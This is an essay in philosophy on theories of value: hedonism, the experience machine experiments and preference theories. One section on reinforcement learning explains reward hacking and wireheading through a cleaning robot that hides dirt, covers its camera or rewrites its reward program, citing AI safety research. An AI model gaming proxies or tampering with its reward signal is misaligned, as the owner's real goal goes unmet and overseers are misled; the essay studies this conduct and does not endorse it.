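# Can value be identified with a maximised quantity? Theories of value, wireheading and reward proxies

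## What it means to identify value with a quantity

A theory of value is an account of what makes things good. Several influential theories treat goodness as an amount. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham held in 1789 that a life is better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains, and later theorists replaced pleasure with satisfied preferences. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, uses a similar idea. The designer expresses the goal as a number that the program receives, and training favours whatever behaviour increases that number.

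A program that can alter this number directly may get the maximum score without doing its job. Researchers call this wireheading. Whether we can conclude anything about value from it, for instance that pleasure cannot be what makes a life good or that no goal worth having can be expressed as a single number, depends on what it means to identify value with a quantity. The phrase covers at least three claims.

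### Numbers, amounts and readings

Suppose a person can compare any two of her options, and does so consistently: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Given a finite list of options, numbers can stand for her ranking. The worst option gets 1, the next 2, and so on upwards, with equal numbers for ties. The representation claim goes no further than this: a number can represent how good each option is. Someone who accepts it has taken no view about what makes the options good. The numbers 5, 80 and 81 would do as well as 1, 2 and 3, because only their order carries information. (Rankings that include gambles can fix more than order, and theorems about utility functions, which are assignments of numbers to outcomes that represent an order of preference, give the conditions.)

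The amount claim, which is much stronger, is that value is an amount of one kind of thing, such as pleasure, and that options differ in value only because they contain more or less of that thing.

The reading claim is stronger still, in a different way. It is the claim that value is the reading of a stored quantity, meaning a number or state in a register, a memory or a brain that an agent's actions can change directly. If the reading claim is true, anyone who raises the reading has made things better, however they did it.

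Temperature shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. A quarter-litre cup of boiling water is hotter than a 150-litre bath at 35 °C, and the numbers 100 and 35 represent that correctly. But the bath holds about 210 times as much heat, in the everyday sense of thermal energy, measured from the freezing point. So being hotter does not consist in containing more heat. The reading claim is also false of temperature. If someone holds a match under the bulb of a wall thermometer, the reading can climb to 60 °C while the room stays at 18 °C. The representation claim is still true, because a false reading is no reason to doubt that a number can represent the room's temperature.

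It does not follow that value behaves in the same way. A thermometer reading is a sign of the room's temperature, which is what a cold person cares about. A hedonist can answer that pleasure is not a sign of any further good. On her view, pleasure corresponds to the warmth of the room, and an electrode that produces pleasure is like a stove that produces warmth. Much of the later argument depends on whether she is entitled to that answer.

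### Well-being and three families of theory

The philosophical debate is mostly about well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers use the word for what is non-instrumentally good for a person, meaning good in itself rather than as a means to something else. A visit to the dentist is good as a means because it spares the patient later pain, and freedom from pain may be good in itself. Well-being is also limited to what is good for the person. In the encyclopedia's example, the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good *for* the painting. A gift to charity can likewise be morally good, but that leaves open whether making it was good for the giver.

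Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good for someone in itself and only pain is bad. In Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends on its duration and intensity, so the value of a whole life is its balance of pleasure over pain.

Preference theory, or desire theory, is the view that what is good for someone is the satisfaction of their preferences. A preference is satisfied when the world matches it, so a convincing illusion of having written a great novel would not satisfy a person's desire to write one.

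According to objective list theory, several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for someone whether or not they enjoy or want them. Some defenders also explain what puts an item on the list, for example that it perfects human nature, while others hold that each item simply advances well-being in its own way.

Bentham's hedonism is a plain case of the amount claim, and so is a preference theory on which a life is better the more satisfied desire it contains. But some preference theories do not simply add up satisfied desires. An objective list theorist who counts both knowledge and friendship normally rejects the amount claim because the two are different things. She may still accept the representation claim if she thinks one can rank any two lives.

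None of the three families has to accept the reading claim as a general thesis. Preference theory is furthest from it, because the would-be novelist's preference is satisfied only if the novel exists, whatever state their brain is in. Hedonism is closest, because pleasure is a state of the person that a drug or an electric current might change directly.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program or machine that chooses what to do. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action. It also receives a number, called the reward signal. The reward function is the rule or program that computes this number from states of the world, or from observations of them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds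 around a grid. Its reward function is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

A standard agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, or the expected sum where chance plays a part. With a fixed number of steps one can simply add. Where the process has no fixed end, designers usually apply a discount factor γ (gamma), a number of at least 0 and below 1, and the agent maximises the discounted sum

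r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full when it comes next, for 0.9 when it comes one step later, and for about 0.35 when it comes ten steps later. Discounting also keeps the total finite. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case.

The formula leaves out what the designer wanted. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) adds this by defining two rewards. The implemented reward depends only on the observation. The intended reward depends on the true state of the world, and the agent neither observes nor optimises this reward. The intended objective is what the designer wants achieved, and a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

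### A robot, four rooms and a camera

A house has four dirty rooms, and its owner wants a robot to clean them. At every time step, the robot's camera scans all four rooms and reports a room as clean if the image shows no dirt. A program then awards 1 point for each room reported clean. The points are the reward signal, the program is the reward function, and clean rooms are the intended objective.

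No new dirt arrives. In one step, the robot can clean a room or push a room's dirt under the furniture, out of view. It can also cover the camera in one step, which works for all four rooms at once because a black image shows no dirt. Or it can use one step to edit the program so that it awards 1,000 points per step whatever the camera shows.

| What the robot does | Points per step, once finished | Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) | Clean rooms | What kind of act it is |
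|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans | 4 | 34.39 | 4 | Honest work |
| Pushes dirt out of view | 4 | 34.39 | 0 | Gaming a proxy |
| Covers the camera | 4 | 40 | 0 | Tampering with the reward function's input |
| Edits the program | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | Tampering with the reward function |

Cleaning earns 1 point, then 2, then 3, and 4 at every step after that, for a discounted total of 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 + 29.16 = 34.39. Covering the camera earns 4 at every step from the start, for a total of 40. The score is the same for a clean house as for one with dirt under the sofas, and it is higher for a house where the robot has only covered its camera. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, because the real ceiling is the largest number the memory can hold. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, one tile of a grid lets the agent replace every reward it receives with the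 largest number feasible in the programming language, about 10¹⁶.

The acts differ in where, if anywhere, they break the link between the state of the floor and the score. When the robot cleans, the points go up because the rooms are clean. When it hides the dirt, the camera and the program both work as their maker intended, but the rule is faulty. It uses "no dirt in view" as a proxy for "clean", and the rooms now have no dirt in view without being clean. When the robot covers the lens, the image no longer depends on the rooms, though the program still applies its rule correctly to the black picture. When the robot edits the program, the camera may still accurately report four dirty rooms, but that report no longer affects the points.

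Reward hacking means getting a high score on a proxy without achieving the intended objective, and it includes all the robot's options here except cleaning. Reward tampering is a narrower term for interfering with the process that produces the reward signal, as the robot does when it covers the lens or edits the program.

The same house can be used to test the three claims about value. The reading claim fails because the score is a stored quantity, so the claim implies that an edited program would be the best result available, even though the owner would still have four dirty rooms. The representation claim and the amount claim both hold of the owner's goal by stipulation, since what the owner wants is a number between 0 and 4 and an amount of one kind of thing.

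*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes similar robots. A cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes might close its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans up might make new messes first. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. In the paper's test for whether a proxy can mislead the robot, the proxy and the true reward must rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. If each room is truly worth 1 but the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms together, although the true totals are 1 and 2. The camera score has the same defect, because cleaning three rooms and leaving the fourth earns 3 points per step, while hiding all the dirt earns 4 and leaves no room clean.

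The line between hiding dirt and covering the camera is less sharp than the table suggests. A robot could throw a sheet over a heap of dirt, hang the sheet in the doorway, or drape it over the lens, and in every case the camera would show exactly what was in front of it. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as pushing the relation between the input and the task-relevant features of the world beyond its intended range of variation. Sometimes there will be no exact answer to how much variation a designer intended. In a version of their diamond grid, the agent sees only four tiles and can add fake diamonds that stay in its view as it moves. It gets the most reward by filling all four tiles with fakes and then going to the goal area. They class this as a kind of gaming in which a false input fools the reward function.

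An agent can also tamper with the reward function in a less obvious way. Designers often train the function on human feedback, and the agent can influence the people who give that feedback or the resulting updates. For example, a robot could persuade its owner to rate dusty rooms as clean. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and count it as a form of reward function tampering.

The right repair depends on which of these failures has occurred. Africa and Ting argue that the remedy for a badly specified reward is to specify it better, whereas the remedy for manipulation of the measurement is to design the system so that the agent cannot control its reward signal. A second camera at floor level would detect the dirt under the sofas. A rule that gives no reward for a black image would stop the robot from getting reward by covering the lens, but not by taping a photograph of four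 clean rooms in front of it. No wording of the rule would stop a robot that has learned to rewrite it.

### The word "wireheading"

Researchers observed wireheading in rats before it had a name. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) and *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported experiments on electrical stimulation as a reward, in which rats pressed a pedal to send current into their own brains. The name comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, beginning with the novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), where a wirehead is someone with an implant that stimulates the pleasure centres of the brain. Most wireheads in these stories die because they neglect everything else. AI researchers later applied the term to machines, and some, including Africa and Ting, trace it directly to the rat experiments.

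Definitions of "wireheading" differ in scope. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reserves the word for rewriting the source code of the reward function and lists input tampering separately, so only the robot that edits its program would qualify. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* applies it to tampering with the physical implementation of the reward, including the sensor that counts the score in a board game, but treats the robot that covers its camera as a problem of goals the agent can only partly observe. Africa and Ting include any interference with how rewards are computed or observed, and *AIXIjs* likewise describes the agent taking control of its reward signal, its sensors or both. In this wider sense, wireheading is the same as reward tampering and includes both covering the camera and editing the program. Putting dirt under the sofa is not wireheading under any of these definitions.

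## Hedonism and the experience machine

A wirehead in Larry Niven's stories has a great deal of pleasure and little else. If hedonism is true, the only thing wrong with such a life, for the person living it, is that it tends to be short. Many philosophers think something else is wrong with it. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a similar imaginary case, does not prove that hedonism is false, although ethics textbooks commonly treated it as proof for decades. The case for hedonism is also stronger than that treatment suggests.

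### The case for hedonism

Bentham opened his main work on morals by placing mankind "under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, reads him as claiming both that pleasure and pain motivate everything people do and that only pleasure has value. A hedonist about well-being can reject the first claim, because people may want fame or truth for its own sake and still benefit only from the enjoyment it brings. She can also limit the second claim to well-being, leaving open whether there are other kinds of value, such as beauty.

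Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, divides hedonism into two claims, that only pleasurable experience is good for people and that it is good because it is pleasurable. Someone could accept the first claim but reject the second by holding that pleasure is good because it fulfils human nature.

The main argument for hedonism starts from a thought that many non-hedonists share, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts as a question: how could anything benefit me except insofar as I enjoy it? Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) reports the common feeling that an event with no effect on a person's experiences does not "touch" her in the way a benefit or harm must. Crisp cites the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick for a similar starting point, that well-being is a matter of conscious experience alone.

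Crisp supports the thought with an example. R writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, has all the virtues and runs her own life, but takes no pleasure in any of it. She may act from duty or because she believes her work is valuable. Crisp thinks it implausible that her life is good for her. He adds that R could hardly care about her own well-being, since caring about something involves being pleased or pained by how it fares.

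A critic might reject hedonism while admitting that it is hard to say what R gets out of her life. If R's discoveries do her no good until she enjoys them, then enjoyment is necessary for a benefit. It does not follow that the size of the benefit is the amount of enjoyment. Similarly, a plant needs water to grow, but its height does not depend on water alone. Once R enjoyed her discoveries, they might add something to her life beyond the enjoyment. Bramble describes the step from "only what touches us can benefit us" to hedonism as relatively small, but the whole claim that the amount of enjoyment determines the size of the benefit is part of that step.

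### Bentham's measure

The natural way to combine Bentham's two factors, intensity and duration, is to multiply them, count pains as negative and add everything up. Suppose a woman spends 90 minutes at a concert, at an intensity of 4, and then walks home through cold rain for 30 minutes, at −2. Her evening comes to

90 × 4 − 30 × 2 = 300.

If she had stayed home and read a light novel for 240 minutes at an intensity of 1, the total would have been 240, so the concert was better for her.

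This calculation needs a common unit, because knowing only that the concert was more intense than the novel does not show which option had the higher total. If the concert's intensity had been 3, it would still have been the more intense pleasure, but the evening would have come to 210, less than the novel's total. The unit must also cover pains. If the walk was three times as unpleasant as the figure of −2 suggests, the evening comes to 180, and again she should have stayed at home.

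It also needs a zero point. Suppose someone sets the zero one unit lower, so that every intensity goes up by 1. The evening out now scores 90 × 5 − 30 × 1 = 420, and the novel scores 240 × 2 = 480. The novel now ranks higher, although nobody's feelings have changed. Lowering the zero doesn't change the ranking of evenings of equal length, but it favours longer evenings over shorter ones, so a hedonist who compares long lives with short ones has to know where zero lies.

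Crisp sketches a way to supply both a zero and a unit. An experience is above zero if the person would rather have it than have no experience. A unit could then be one minute of an experience that she prefers to no experience with some stipulated strength, though that strength still has to be measured. He thinks the most promising method is to ask people repeatedly during the day how they feel at that moment. The answers can be unreliable because people get irritated by the prompts, answer lazily, or stop enjoying an activity when a question interrupts it. A hedonist should treat such an answer as a measurement, like a thermometer reading, since ticking a higher box does not make anyone better off.

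The last requirement is that value adds up across time. Bentham's total is the same whatever order the minutes come in. Some philosophers object that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which starts well and declines, even when their totals are equal. A hedonist can reply that hope, dread and memory already affect how each minute feels, so two such lives would rarely have equal totals. If the totals are equal, she has to say the lives are equally good.

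### What pleasures have in common

Pleasures can be added together only if they have something in common to add. Bentham tended to think of pleasure as a kind of sensation. The usual objection is that eating a good meal, walking briskly in the country and listening to music seem to have no sensation in common.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested that pleasantness might be like the volume of a sound. A bell and a car horn sound quite different, yet we can rank both by loudness. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp disagrees, arguing that anyone can pick out the loudness in each sound, but a person who attends to an enjoyable meal and an enjoyable walk finds no similar property that they share. His later work is more favourable to a common quality. The Stanford entry cites his comparison with colours, which differ greatly but are all colours. Buscicchi also defends the view that pleasure is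 a feeling, partly on neuroscientific evidence. That evidence might help where introspection fails, since people could be poor at noticing what their enjoyments share.

The alternative is that pleasures are united by our attitude to them. On the simplest version, a pleasure is an experience that the subject wants to continue. But someone may enjoy a faint whiff of scent because it is passing, and feel sick at the idea of more. Someone may also want an experience to continue and be disappointed when it does. Crisp therefore removes the reference to the future, so that enjoying an experience means wanting that very experience while having it. The subject must want it because of how it feels, since an artist who finds creative work acutely stressful might want the experience on principle without enjoying it.

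This version, which philosophers call preference hedonism, is close to the rival theory that satisfied desires are what benefit us. If wanting an experience can make it good for me, why can't wanting a friendship make the friendship good for me? Crisp replies that the valuable thing is a combination of an experience and the subject's liking it. He says that restricting value to experiences is not arbitrary, because hedonism began from the conviction that only experience counts.

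I think a critic could fairly say that this reply weakens another of Crisp's arguments. He objects to the claim that enjoyed appreciation of a novel benefits us partly because it is appreciation. If appreciation contributes alongside enjoyment, he asks, why can it not contribute alone? Yet his own account of pleasure combines an experience with a desire for it, and he does not suppose that either has value without the other. The hedonist therefore needs a reason to reject this particular combination, since both sides can appeal to combinations.

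The choice between the two accounts also affects Bentham's measure. If pleasure is a single feeling, intensity is how much of that feeling there is. If it is a wanted experience, intensity is the strength of the wanting, which Crisp says has more than one aspect. A desire is stronger if it moves a person to act in a wider range of circumstances, or if she feels more satisfaction when she gets its object. A desire can be strong in the first way and weak in the second. For example, a smoker may cross town at midnight for a cigarette and hardly notice smoking it. A theorist who wants a single number for the intensity of that pleasure has to decide how much each aspect counts.

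### The oyster and the higher pleasures

Crisp also devised the best-known test of whether enough mild pleasure can outweigh any other kind of life. A soul in heaven may choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who is successful, cheerful and popular and dies at 77, and the life of an oyster. The oyster feels only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. To get rid of the oyster life, the angel in charge offers to make it as long as the soul likes.

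On Bentham's measure, the soul should choose the oyster's life if it is long enough. If Haydn gets 1,000 units of net pleasure a year for 77 years, his total is 77,000. An oyster that gets one unit a year passes that total after 77,000 years. The exact figures do not matter, because any sum that grows by the same positive amount every year will eventually exceed any fixed number.

A hedonist can accept the result, and some people do. She might add that nobody has a reliable sense of how much 77,000 years of anything is. John Stuart Mill, Bentham's most famous follower, instead held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the test of quality is the preference of people who know both pleasures. If they place one so far above the other that they "would not resign it for any quantity of the other", it is the higher pleasure.

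The standard objection presents Mill with a dilemma. If a higher pleasure is better because it is more pleasant, its higher quality is just a greater quantity of pleasure. If it is better for another reason, for example because it is nobler, then nobility is good for people and hedonism is false. Mill could avoid the dilemma by saying that nobility makes an experience more pleasant and that only the pleasantness adds value. Crisp once offered Mill this defence but finds it unsatisfactory, because it does not explain why nobility should not count in its own right.

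His revised defence starts with simple pleasures. Someone who enjoyed a glass of lemonade will explain that it was cool and sweet, so quality already enters into her enjoyment. If she compares it with reading *Pride and Prejudice*, she may say that no amount of lemonade would ever give her as much enjoyment, because she enjoyed the novel's wit and its portrayal of character. Quantity still matters among the higher pleasures: *Pride and Prejudice* ranks above Jane Austen's juvenile *Love and Friendship* partly because it is longer and the enjoyment is more intense. On this account, the wit explains why she enjoys the book so much, but only her enjoyment makes reading it good for her.

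This seems to me a consistent form of hedonism, but it is no longer Bentham's, because it gives up either the single total or the equal weighting of equal pleasures. One option is to score each life with two numbers, one for higher pleasures and one for lower, and to compare the second only when the first is tied. Haydn's life is then better than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives. Unfortunately, one extra minute of Austen also outweighs a lifetime of every bodily comfort. The other option is to keep a single total and count later years for less. If the oyster's first century adds 100 units, the second 50, the third 25 and so on, the total never reaches 200. But the oyster's thousandth century feels exactly like its first, so if the value of an experience depends only on how pleasant it is, a hedonist has no obvious reason to count the later century for less.

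Crisp then makes the case harder by supposing that the angel alters the soul's desires, so that it wants the oyster's experiences far more strongly than anything in Haydn's life, and goes on wanting them throughout. On preference hedonism, experiences that are wanted more strongly are enjoyed more, so the oyster's life would be better. Crisp accepts this conclusion, and suggests that we resist it because we are judging by our own preference for Haydn's life, or because we think creativity is valuable apart from enjoyment. Hedonism denies that creativity has such value, so he needs some independent reason to think that we are wrong about it.

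### Nozick's machine

Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and again in *The Examined Life* (1989). In the thought experiment, neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose your experiences in advance, for the rest of your life if you like, and once inside you do not remember choosing them. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

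Nozick thought that we would not, and that we would be right. We want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, we want to be a certain sort of person, and we want contact with a reality that people have not manufactured. Bramble sets out the argument against hedonism as follows:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
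3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, so a hedonist has to deny a premise, and some deny the second. Fred Feldman, an American philosopher, proposed a hedonism in which pleasure taken in something true adds more to well-being than the same pleasure taken in something false. This gives the right verdict on the machine, but it lets facts outside a person's experience change the value of her pleasures, and most of the argument for hedonism was that such facts do not affect her. Other philosophers suggest that the machine could not supply the real pleasures of love or free choice. Nozick stipulates that it can, and even if it could not, the objection would succeed only if the missing pleasures were so valuable that nothing else in the machine made up for them.

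Bramble says that Nozick does not argue for the first premise, and that he asks what we would choose only to help us see that plugging in would be bad for us. Feldman instead reads the 1974 text as a claim about what people care about. The difference matters for evidence because people might refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to their well-being, such as fear of electrodes or a duty to their children.

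Many philosophers have nevertheless relied on the refusals themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the most plausible version of this argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people prefer reality, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself. The best explanation of why it matters to them is that reality is good for them. Both steps depend on facts about people that psychologists can investigate.

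### Changing the scenario

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand. Sixty-six, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as that the machine might malfunction.

They may also have been attached to the life they already had. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013) describes some of the evidence for it. In one experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10 per cent accepted a free swap. In another study, researchers offered two groups of electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Around 60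 per cent of each group preferred the combination they were told they already had, and only 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

Reversing the story can test for the bias. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside an experience machine, and to say whether they would like to be unplugged. About 24 students answered each version of the story, which differed in what life outside was like. Only 3 of 24 chose reality when it meant a maximum-security prison, while half did when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

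The Internet Encyclopedia gives the prison result as its figure for the reversed scenario, but this result is weak evidence of a preference for the status quo, since anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Monaco result is stronger evidence. If people valued both pleasure and reality and had no attachment to their present lives, nearly all of them should have chosen to leave the machine for Monaco. But Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the bias is still present in the reversed scenario and now favours the machine, because that is what people are used to. De Brigard still defends his reading in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds that aversion to risk also influences people's choices.

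Weijers tried to remove the attachment from both sides. In his scenario a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now settle permanently in one or the other, and will not remember choosing. The question tells participants to ignore the effects on family and society and asks "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself". This time 54.5 per cent chose the machine. (Rowland gives the sample as 82 people, but a note in Weijers's paper counts 77, which fits the percentage better: 42 of 77.)

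Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, breaks down the difference of about 40 percentage points between Boris's case and Nozick's. Tidying up the original story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and the half-and-half past for 12. The half-and-half past, which is the change aimed most directly at the status quo, therefore produced less than a third of the effect. Choosing for a stranger may weaken the same bias, as Weijers intended, but it may also have other effects, such as making people more willing to gamble with a life that is not theirs.

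The philosopher Basil Smith offered a competing explanation in 2011, arguing that people who stay put may be keeping something they have good reason to value, above all their relationships. Weijers tested a version of this idea on Americans recruited online. Of 140 people offered a vastly more enjoyable life in a machine, 42 per cent thought they should accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own and would be out of contact either way, and 68 per cent of this group thought they should accept. The people in the machine would be simulations in both cases, but the second group could no longer keep their real relationships by staying in reality. That difference seems to have changed the answer for about a quarter of participants.

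Rowland raises a more basic problem with using any of these results to support hedonism. In Weijers's scenarios, the machine is much more pleasant than reality. Someone who thinks that reality is good for us, but that a large gain in pleasure is better, will send Boris to the machine. She gives the same answer as a hedonist even though she rejects hedonism. The experimenter has to make the machine and reality equally pleasant to find out whether people give reality any weight at all.

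Rowland presented 81 people recruited online with a case in which a man named Boris will be equally happy, for equally long, whether he chooses reality or the experience machine. Seventy-three chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven wrote explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or still believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

| What participants considered | Study | People | Chose the machine |
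|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 scenario | Weijers, 2013 | 79 | 16% |
| Already in the machine; reality is prison | De Brigard, 2010 | 24 | 87% |
| Already in the machine; reality is wealth in Monaco | De Brigard, 2010 | about 24 | 50% |
| Boris, half his life in each; machine far more pleasant | Weijers, 2013 | 77 or 82 | 54.5% |
| Own life; machine far more pleasant | Weijers, 2019 | 140 | 42% |
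| The same, with family and friends already gone | Weijers, 2019 | 101 | 68% |
| Boris, with both lives equally happy | Rowland | 81 | 10% |

The wording matters a great deal. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, whose study the Internet Encyclopedia reports, found that acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent when a pill replaced the machine, although their pill changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. Philosophers were no more likely than other people to stick to the story. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality gave reasons that ignored or embellished it, against 39 per cent of other people. Refusals of the original machine are therefore weak evidence that reality is good for us. But the experiments don't support hedonism either, since in nearly all of them a large share of people turned down the more pleasant life.

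### Two lives with the same experiences

Eden Lin's *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016) proposed dropping the question of whether to plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lin instead asks us to compare two whole lives that are identical in experience and differ only in their relation to reality. If one is better for the person who lives it, something other than experience affects well-being.

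Crisp (2003) compares two such lives. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is brave, witty and loving, chooses her own path, and enjoys all of it. Q spends her life from birth in a machine that replays P's experiences exactly. Neither has to give up a familiar life or trust a new machine, and they have the same amount of pleasure at every moment. According to hedonism, they are equally well off. Crisp defends hedonism but concedes that most of us will recoil from this conclusion.

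Bramble does not find this version stronger. He finds it much more intuitive that P and Q are equally well off than that someone halfway through an ordinary life would do best to plug in. If he is right, some of the original thought experiment's force came from having to abandon a life, as critics of the experiments suspected.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer give another reason for caution. P's life contributes something to the world and Q's does not, so our judgement that P is better off may really be a judgement that she does more good. We could remove this difference by changing the example so that P's novel burns unread, her discoveries are lost when she dies, and Q's machine replays that life instead. I expect many people would still prefer to have been P, though fewer than before, but I know of no experiment that has tested this.

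Rowland's study is the closest thing to a test, but participants could choose only the machine or reality, not "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, this omission is serious enough to undermine the result. Rowland replies that he asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality indicated that it made no difference. Indifferent participants should also have split roughly evenly between the two options, but the actual responses did not.

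Buscicchi's objection, which he calls the Freebie Problem, is harder to answer. He argues that the comparison makes one of the options irrational to choose. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true and gives a 1 per cent chance to the view that contact with reality is worth 10 units of well-being. Choosing reality gains her 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units in expectation and loses her nothing, because pleasure is equal on both sides, so she should always choose it. A survey in which 90 per cent of people choose reality could therefore be a survey of people who are almost sure that hedonism is true.

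The objection works against the survey, because respondents had to judge what Boris should choose. It has much less force against Lin's argument as stated, which is about whether P's life was in fact better than Q's and so involves no choice to hedge. A person who is nearly certain of hedonism should say that the two lives were probably equally good. Many of us do not say this, and the hedonist still has to explain why.

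### Explaining the judgement away

Hedonists have mostly tried to show that we would judge P better off even if she were not. Crisp's main explanation uses the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it. Someone absorbed in a game enjoys it more than someone who keeps checking whether she is having fun. If caring about achievement and truth for their own sake gives people more pleasure, a hedonist would expect people to care about them in this way, and would even recommend it.

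To explain where such values came from, he suggests that early humans who valued accomplishment would have hunted better and received more food and esteem from their group, while those who cared about honesty would have been harder to deceive. Matthew Silverstein gives a related account based on individual learning, in which desires that lead to happiness grow stronger, including the desire to keep in touch with reality, and our judgements about well-being follow our desires. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that this account requires pleasure to shape all our desires, but people who turn down a more pleasant life appear to be counterexamples. A weaker version, in which pleasure is only one influence on our desires, is more plausible but explains less.

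Bramble raises three difficulties for such accounts. First, they do not explain how wanting something for oneself turns into the judgement that it is good for people in general. Second, some people, himself included, find it obvious that plugging in would not be best, yet doubt that they have the desires in question. Third, the accounts leave unclear which judgements about well-being we can still trust.

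The last difficulty seems to me the most serious. Evolution explains our attachment to pleasure and our horror of pain at least as easily as it explains our interest in truth. Crisp answers that the value of pleasure looks less dependent on culture, since all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain. But we would expect that of any trait that helped every human population to survive. A better reply for the hedonist is that someone with toothache learns how bad it is from the pain itself, not from inherited opinion. This is a good reason to believe that pain is bad, but it gives us no reason to believe that nothing else is bad, which is the only claim in dispute over P and Q.

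Crisp also argues against the rival goods one by one. He suggests that we may overrate achievement, since writing *War and Peace* looks less impressive beside creating a universe. He also suggests that self-government may require a kind of free will that nobody has, in which case P has no more of it than Q. The first argument shows at most that human achievements are small, and even a small benefit is enough to make P's life better than Q's. The second, if it succeeds, rules out only self-government, and P still has her friends and her knowledge.

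In a later essay, *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp calls the machine a distraction. He imagines one that connects everybody to a single shared world, where they make real choices, form friendships with one another and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that takes as much planning and skill as the real one. This world offers much of what Q lacked, which suggests that we were troubled more by her lack of friends and achievements than by the electrodes. Critics of hedonism had asked about such goods long before Nozick, by comparing two people with equal pleasure, only one of whom has much knowledge.

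The experiments do not undermine that comparison, since it involves no machine and no change of life. It gives a real but modest reason to think that pleasure is not the only thing that is good for us. It does not settle how much the other things matter, or show that R, who enjoys none of them, is well off. Crisp claims only that hedonism is a reasonable view. Many critics of hedonism concluded from the machine that we should care whether our desires are really satisfied. Nozick had meant it to count against that view too, because he thought contact with reality matters whether or not anyone wants it.

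## Preference theories and changed preferences

On a preference theory, the experience machine is bad for most people because it leaves their preferences unsatisfied, even though they feel satisfied inside it.

### Satisfaction and the feeling of satisfaction

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, says a preference is satisfied when someone desires that a thing be the case and it is the case. The person need not feel anything, or even know that it is the case.

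The feeling of satisfaction is a mental state, and a person can have it when their desire has not been satisfied. Heathwood's example is Al Gore, who was delighted for a time because he believed he had won an election that he had not won. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, describes a desire that is satisfied without the feeling. He imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it.

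Parfit thinks it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better, so he limits the theory to preferences about one's own life. But even these preferences can depend on facts one never learns. Suppose a man does his best to be a good parent and then goes into exile, where no news can reach him. His children's lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. Parfit says this is bad for the father, because he wanted above all to be a successful parent and was not. He thinks it would be just as bad if the children's troubles began after their father's death, since death would only ensure that he never found out.

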